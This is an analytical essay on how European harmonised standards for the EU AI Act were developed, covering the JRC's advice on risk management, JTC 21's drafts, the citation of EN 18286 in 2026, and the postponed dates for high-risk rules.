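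The law was less explicit when the JRC began its work. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) recounts that the Council, which represents the member states, added the words "health, safety and fundamental rights" to the sentence in Article 9 on identifying risks. The paper also mentions another possible reading, in which risk management is mainly a duty about how a company organises itself and affects individuals only indirectly, but it leaves the question open. Even on that reading, a company would need to know which risks its procedures are for, and the Council's wording settles that in favour of the JRC's objection.

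### What changed between the draft and M/593

The work plan analysis came out five days before the Commission adopted M/593. A comparison of the adopted text with the December draft gives little sign that the analysis affected the request.

| | Draft of 5 December 2022 | M/593, adopted 22 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "in support of safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" | "in support of Union policy on artificial intelligence" |
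| Subjects | Ten | The same ten |
| Work programme | Four months after adoption | 22 September 2023, also four months |
| First progress report | Ten months after adoption | 22 March 2024, also ten months |
| Deadline for the standards | 31 January 2025 | 30 April 2025 |

The three months that M/593 added to the draft's deadline roughly made up for the delay in adopting the request. In January 2023 the JRC still expected the Commission to adopt it early in the year. Adoption at the end of that month would have given CEN and CENELEC 24 months under the draft's deadline, while M/593 gave them a little over 23.

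The new title has no obvious connection with the JRC's findings either. The JRC's main conclusions concerned particular standards and their concept of risk. The European Commission had already tied risk management to health, safety and fundamental rights in its December draft, a month before JTC 21 proposed its road map, so an analysis of the road map could not have given the Commission the idea.

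Five days would also have been too short to make any substantial change, because consultations were required before adoption. Officials could have used unpublished findings earlier in the spring, but the changes to the title and the deadline do not suggest that they did.

The influence seems to have run mostly in the other direction. In January, the JRC reviewers followed the articles of the Act, treating accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as one requirement and leaving out conformity assessment. The economics database EconPapers gives the keywords for the work plan analysis in its entry for Soler Garrido and colleagues. They are "artificial intelligence", "standards" and the ten subjects of the request, which include conformity assessment and list accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately.

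### Independent of whom?

The May publication has eight authors. EconPapers gives a JRC affiliation for five of them and none for the other three, the DG CNECT officials Evas, André and Scalzo. The IEEE review had thanked all three in January for their support and "excellent teamwork".

The work plan analysis nevertheless describes itself as "independent", which is fair if the word means independent of the standards bodies and of companies with products to certify. Its authors had no evident commercial interest in whether JTC 21 chose an ISO/IEC standard, an IEEE standard or a new European one. But the JRC was not completely separate from JTC 21, since it had followed discussions in the committee's strategic advisory group and used them in January to update its list of gaps.

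Officials from the Commission department that wanted the standards took part in the analysis, so it was not independent of that department. They had asked for ten standards in about two years and had reason to welcome the conclusion that existing work covered some of what was needed and that JTC 21 had plans for much of the rest. Their participation also helped, because they knew what the Commission meant by its own proposal. It does not weaken the finding on risk, which anyone can check by comparing the definition in ISO/IEC 23894 with Article 9.

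Shared authorship is a bigger problem for claims about influence. When the Commission and the JRC later took the same position, the JRC may have persuaded the Commission, DG CNECT may have brought its position into the JRC's analysis, or the two may have worked it out together. A published text written by both groups does not show which happened.

### JTC 21 writes its own standard

JTC 21 had started to move towards a European risk management standard before the work plan analysis appeared in May. The IEEE review, published in January 2023, mentions a recent proposal for a project called "Risk catalogue and risk management". The reviewers had compared ISO/IEC 23894 with Article 9 and found that the standard gave too little detail on how the Act's requirements affect one another, how to deal with the risks that remain after mitigation, and how to test a system as part of risk management.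 They expected the new project to fill these gaps. The May analysis may have strengthened the case for a separate standard.

The committee also kept ISO/IEC 23894 and published it as a European standard in February 2024. Werry and colleagues mistakenly call it one of the "Harmonized Standards" that JTC 21 had adopted. This is wrong because adoption by the committee creates no presumption of conformity. A company can use EN ISO/IEC 23894 as general guidance but must still show by other means that it complies with Article 9.

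ETUC reported that by September 2024, JTC 21 had turned down joint development with ISO/IEC and approved new projects on quality management and conformity assessment specifically for the AI Act. Joint development would have required agreeing on one text with countries that have no AI Act to implement. For risk management, this would have meant negotiating over the concept the JRC had objected to.

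The reason ETUC gives for the refusal, the "specificities of the European context", is consistent with the JRC's argument, but JTC 21 could have heard the same argument elsewhere, since it was implicit in the draft request and in the Council's version of Article 9. In his slides, after the political agreement on the Act in December 2023, André also described the Act as product safety legislation with a "fundamental rights' layer". The JRC's contribution was to apply the argument to named standards, which would have made it harder to treat ISO/IEC 23894 or ISO/IEC 42001 as a shortcut.

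In its 2024 brief, the Joint Research Centre wrote that agreeing on new projects for the Act, and on their scope, had often been difficult and had caused delays. JTC 21's draft of the separate standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), went out for public enquiry in May 2026, about a year after the deadline in M/593.

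## 2024 to 2026: what harmonised standards should contain and what became of the advice

In autumn 2024, shortly after the Act became law, JTC 21 counted 37 standardisation activities in support of it. The Joint Research Centre's October brief, whose authors included Evas and André of DG CNECT, described what the finished standards should look like rather than assessing each activity. It drew six characteristics from the final Act and M/593, then set out expectations for each of the ten deliverables. The Centre thought a small group of standards, mostly developed in Europe, would contain the bulk of the requirements and refer to other documents for detail.

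All six characteristics had already appeared on a slide in the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a webinar held on 30 May. Tatjana Evas explained the law, and Josep Soler Garrido of the JRC compared the existing standards with it.

### Two definitions of risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Evas contrasted this with a definition common in management standards, "the effect of uncertainty on an expected result", which covers results that are better than expected as well as worse.

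ISO's own guide to safety standards, ISO Guide 51, uses the same definition as the Act. The disagreement is therefore more between two traditions within ISO than between Europe and ISO. One tradition is concerned with safe products and the other with well-run organisations.

Soler Garrido found that ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 differed from the Act in their objectives and terms, focused on the organisation, offered more guidance than requirements, and left technical gaps. The point about guidance fits ISO/IEC 23894 better, since companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001. The 2024 brief cites the webinar for its conclusion that ISO/IEC 42001 is "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act. The draft of ISO/IEC 42001 had received the highest total in the JRC's 2021 scoring, which recorded only the subjects a document covered.

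*prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a Substack post by adamleonsmith, attributes the verdict to the Commission's AI Office and gives it as the reason ISO/IEC 42001 is not part of EU harmonisation. The slides present it as the JRC's analysis, so a research finding seems to have become known as the regulator's position.

### What the six characteristics rule out

Standards must be tailored to the Act's objectives, which excludes documents that protect the company and consider individuals only incidentally. They must also be about AI systems and products. A standard must require more than a responsible manager and an AI policy, because a company can have both and still sell a defective system. The Joint Research Centre also wanted standards to cover every stage of a system's life, from the first idea to monitoring and updates after sale.

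Third, standards should be prescriptive and clear, because guidance alone cannot give a presumption of conformity. But the JRC warned that too many requirements would be "highly counterproductive", especially if they were abstract or open. Providers would have to document their compliance with each one without knowing what would satisfy an assessor.

As far as possible, the requirements should apply across sectors and types of system, with additions for particular technologies such as computer vision. This excludes both a collection of sector standards with no common core and general clauses that don't make clear how a provider should apply them to its own product. Broad applicability is in some tension with the demand for prescriptive standards, since the more precisely a clause prescribes what to do, the fewer systems it will fit.

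To align with the state of the art, standards cannot be written only for older kinds of AI. In 2024, international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. The request leaves out the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, but a recruitment tool built on such a model is still a high-risk system, so the standards must work for it. Alignment with the state of the art may be the hardest of the six to satisfy, because the Commission defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, while researchers are still learning to measure the failures of systems that companies already sell. A committee can require tests of such a system but have no established test to recommend.

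Finally, the standards should be cohesive, not ten documents written in isolation. For example, training a model to resist manipulated inputs can make it less accurate on ordinary ones, so separate committees working on robustness and accuracy could set conflicting requirements for a provider.

### Expectations for the ten deliverables

The Joint Research Centre pointed drafters working on risk management to the standards under existing product safety laws, but they would need to add what those standards lack, such as coverage of the software life cycle and risks to fundamental rights. Providers should have documented evidence that they have identified and addressed all relevant foreseeable risks, and they should test whether their countermeasures work. Evas's slides add that Article 9 ranks these countermeasures. Removing or reducing the risk through design comes first, then protective measures,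 then information and training, so a warning in the manual cannot replace a feasible design change.

A provider's data measures should respond to the risks it has identified. Article 10 calls for representative, correct and complete datasets, but what counts as representative depends on the use. A set of chest X-rays that represents one hospital's patients well may be unrepresentative of patients in a national screening programme. The JRC wanted standards to include criteria for choosing data quality metrics and specify the evidence a provider needs to justify its choice. Standards should also address bias and the increasingly complex origins of the data in modern systems.

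Ordinary cybersecurity standards protect the servers and networks around a model. They are less useful against attackers who tamper with training data or the model itself, design inputs to mislead it, or extract confidential information from it. The brief cites an earlier JRC report by Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, for the principle that security objectives should apply mainly to the whole system. Defences inside a machine-learning model are imperfect, so no provider could meet a standard that required the model to withstand every attack. A standard could require that a model misled by an attacker cannot cause serious harm by itself. For example, a border control system that compares faces might also read the passport's chip and refer any mismatch to an officer. The provider would assess the threats, set security objectives for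 the system and test whether it meets them.

Evas quoted the Commission's guide to EU product rules, in which "quality" in quality management means the level of safety and other public policy objectives that the law is meant to achieve. A system that satisfies its buyers can still be of poor quality in this sense. The quality management standard should cover every element of Article 17, including design control, testing, incident reporting and monitoring after sale.

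For the other six deliverables, the JRC separated what a standard should specify from what it could leave to providers or other documents.

| Deliverable | What the standard should lay down | What it can leave open or take from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Record keeping | A minimum set of data to log; how to plan, test and document logging | The full list of events for each system |
| Transparency | The content and structure of the information; criteria for making it understandable | Basic categories, from the ISO/IEC transparency taxonomy if it proves sufficient |
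| Human oversight | How to select, implement and test measures | The measures for each system |
| Accuracy | Criteria for choosing metrics and thresholds; reliable measurement and reporting | The metric and figure for each system |
| Robustness | Criteria for choosing measures; test conditions | A complete catalogue of techniques |
| Conformity assessment | Procedures for providers and third parties; criteria for assessors' competence | General principles, from ISO's conformity assessment documents |

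### Rewriting a clause on human oversight

Suppose a draft standard contained the sentence "The provider should ensure appropriate human oversight by adequately trained staff." This fails the JRC's test in several ways. "Should" makes it a recommendation. "Appropriate" and "adequately" leave the provider to decide what is enough, and the sentence has no link to any risk or test. A version closer to the brief might read:

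1. For each remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider shall identify the outputs that a person must be able to question, override or stop, and the time available for doing so.
2. The provider shall choose oversight measures that make this possible, and record its reasons.
3. Before testing, the provider shall set the minimum share of wrong outputs that people must detect within that time, and justify the figure by the severity of the possible harm.
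4. The provider shall test the measures with people similar to the intended users, on cases that include known errors. If the result falls below the minimum, the provider shall change the system or the measures and test again.

A company selling software that screens job applications might decide that recruiters must catch 90% of wrongful rejections. In its test, ten recruiters each review 50 rejections, ten of them wrong, and together catch 62 of the 100 errors. The company suspects automation bias, so it changes the interface to make recruiters record their own opinion before they see the software's. In a second test with new cases, they catch 93.

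The clause mentions neither recruitment nor screen design, so it could apply equally to medical software. It is still specific enough for an assessor to check whether the company set its threshold before the test, as Article 9 requires, whether the participants resembled real users, and what the result was.

### The objection about fundamental rights

The rewritten clause does not settle whether 90% is good enough. Whether it is acceptable to overlook one wrongful rejection in ten is more than an engineering question. Shrishak's doubts about the expertise and incentives of standards bodies are part of a broader objection that private organisations are ill suited to making judgements about fundamental rights. Voters can remove legislators, and judges have to give reasons that a higher court can review, whereas a standards committee works by consensus among the experts who take part.

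Standards committees regularly make decisions about safety. When they limit the electric current that may leak from an appliance, for instance, they can base the limit on measurements of what injures people. There is no comparable measurement for how much discrimination to tolerate in exchange for cheaper recruitment, and courts usually judge case by case whether an interference with a right is justified.

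The brief offers a partial answer. According to the Joint Research Centre, standards should define processes and outcomes, the criteria that providers must observe, and how to test the results, but they do not have to prescribe particular measures for every system. A committee would decide how a company must examine a risk to applicants' rights and prove that its safeguards work, but not which safeguards every recruitment tool needs.

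This reduces the committee's power but leaves much of the judgement to the provider, which has a more direct financial interest in a lenient threshold. The criteria also involve value judgements. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes JTC 21's risk management draft as containing methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve "an acceptable level of risk". After the Commission cites such a standard, an authority that disagrees has to disprove conformity. The JRC's answer is therefore more convincing for standards that require a particular outcome than for those that only require the provider to follow a procedure.

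Wider participation may help. Organisations for consumers, trade unions, small firms, equality bodies and children's rights attended JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The meeting had about 200 registered participants, so these groups were probably a small minority. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission the following year to improve transparency. Greater openness would help outsiders challenge the committee's judgements, but the committee would still make them.

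### The replacement request of 2025

The Commission replaced M/593 on 23 June 2025, almost eight weeks after the deadline for the standards. It wanted the request to match the final AI Act, and CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" in September 2024. The new request kept the scope, the ten deliverables and the technical content, and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC had two months from notification to update their work programme, so the updated programme and the finished standards were due at about the same time.

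Because the technical content was to stay the same, the brief could change little of what the Commission asked for. The more detailed requirements in Annex II still agree with the brief in several places. The Commission defined risk by the probability and severity of harm, told CEN and CENELEC to make the standards "part of one system", and asked for a range of technical options that providers could assess for their own products. But the definition of risk comes directly from Article 3 of the Act, and the Commission would have needed it even without the JRC.

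The rules on international standards match the JRC's advice more closely. CEN and CENELEC should not base a harmonised standard on an ISO or IEC document unless it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and objectives. If a harmonised standard relies on a document with a different focus, the drafters must explain the difference in the foreword and in Annex Z, which links the standard's clauses to the Act. These rules fit the JRC's view of ISO/IEC 42001, which it considered unsuitable as a whole but useful in parts. The JRC may have inspired the rules, but Commission officials co-wrote the brief, and the Commission was already preparing the new request when the brief appeared.

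The European Commission's public position is similar. It prefers to rely on international standards but wants new European ones where international standards do not align with the Act. It gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example.

### From drafts to the first cited standard

ETUC reported that JTC 21 had sent the Commission provisional drafts of six standards, including the one on trustworthiness, in February 2025. By December only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had gone to public enquiry. The Commission had reviewed a working draft on cybersecurity and found that it needed improvements before it could give a presumption of conformity. The drafting team began what ETUC calls "a comprehensive redrafting exercise".

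At the Copenhagen meeting, Commission representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. They also said the Commission would assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. This adds a step for each draft, but correcting a legal fault after the enquiry could take longer.

The enquiry on the quality management draft closed in January 2026, and the draft drew 1,288 comments. ETUC reports that too few national members were in favour and that they represented too small a share of the population. Experts were to spend five days in London in March going through the disputed comments. CEN and CENELEC had published the standard by the end of July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first in support of the Act.

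The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal in October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date it took effect, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. A provider that follows the standard can now rely on a presumption of conformity, but only for its quality management duties under Article 17.

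CEN and CENELEC also held an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but they did not intend to have it harmonised under the Act. Companies may therefore find two European standards on managing AI, only one of which gives them a presumption of conformity.

EN 18286 is the only requested standard known to have reached the Official Journal by December 2026. The table shows the latest reported stage of each document. Most entries come from the ETUC newsletters. The date of the risk management enquiry comes from CEN-CENELEC's draft of prEN 18228, and the cybersecurity entry comes from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026).

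| Deliverable | Document | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Published; cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Finalised in December 2025 and sent to the Commission; out for public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Record keeping, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to the Commission before enquiry, early 2026 |
| Accuracy, robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Due to go to the Commission, February 2026 |
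| Data governance and quality | prEN 18284 on datasets; prEN 18283 on bias | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft of July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Framework standard | Draft expected in December 2025 |

JTC 21 has covered the ten deliverables with eight main documents, in line with the JRC's preference for a small core. It also allowed for the use of international standards where they might fit. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, could support part of Article 12 if the Commission's assessment is positive.

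### The new dates for high-risk systems

The JRC had wanted the standards published well before August 2026, when the first high-risk rules were due to apply. The standards were delayed, and EU legislators postponed the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives this delay as one of the reasons, together with the late appointment of national authorities. The Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026, nine days before the rules had been due to apply.

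| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the obligations will apply even if some standards are missing. Unless the Commission extends it, the request to CEN and CENELEC will expire on 28 February 2027, about nine months before the first of the new dates.
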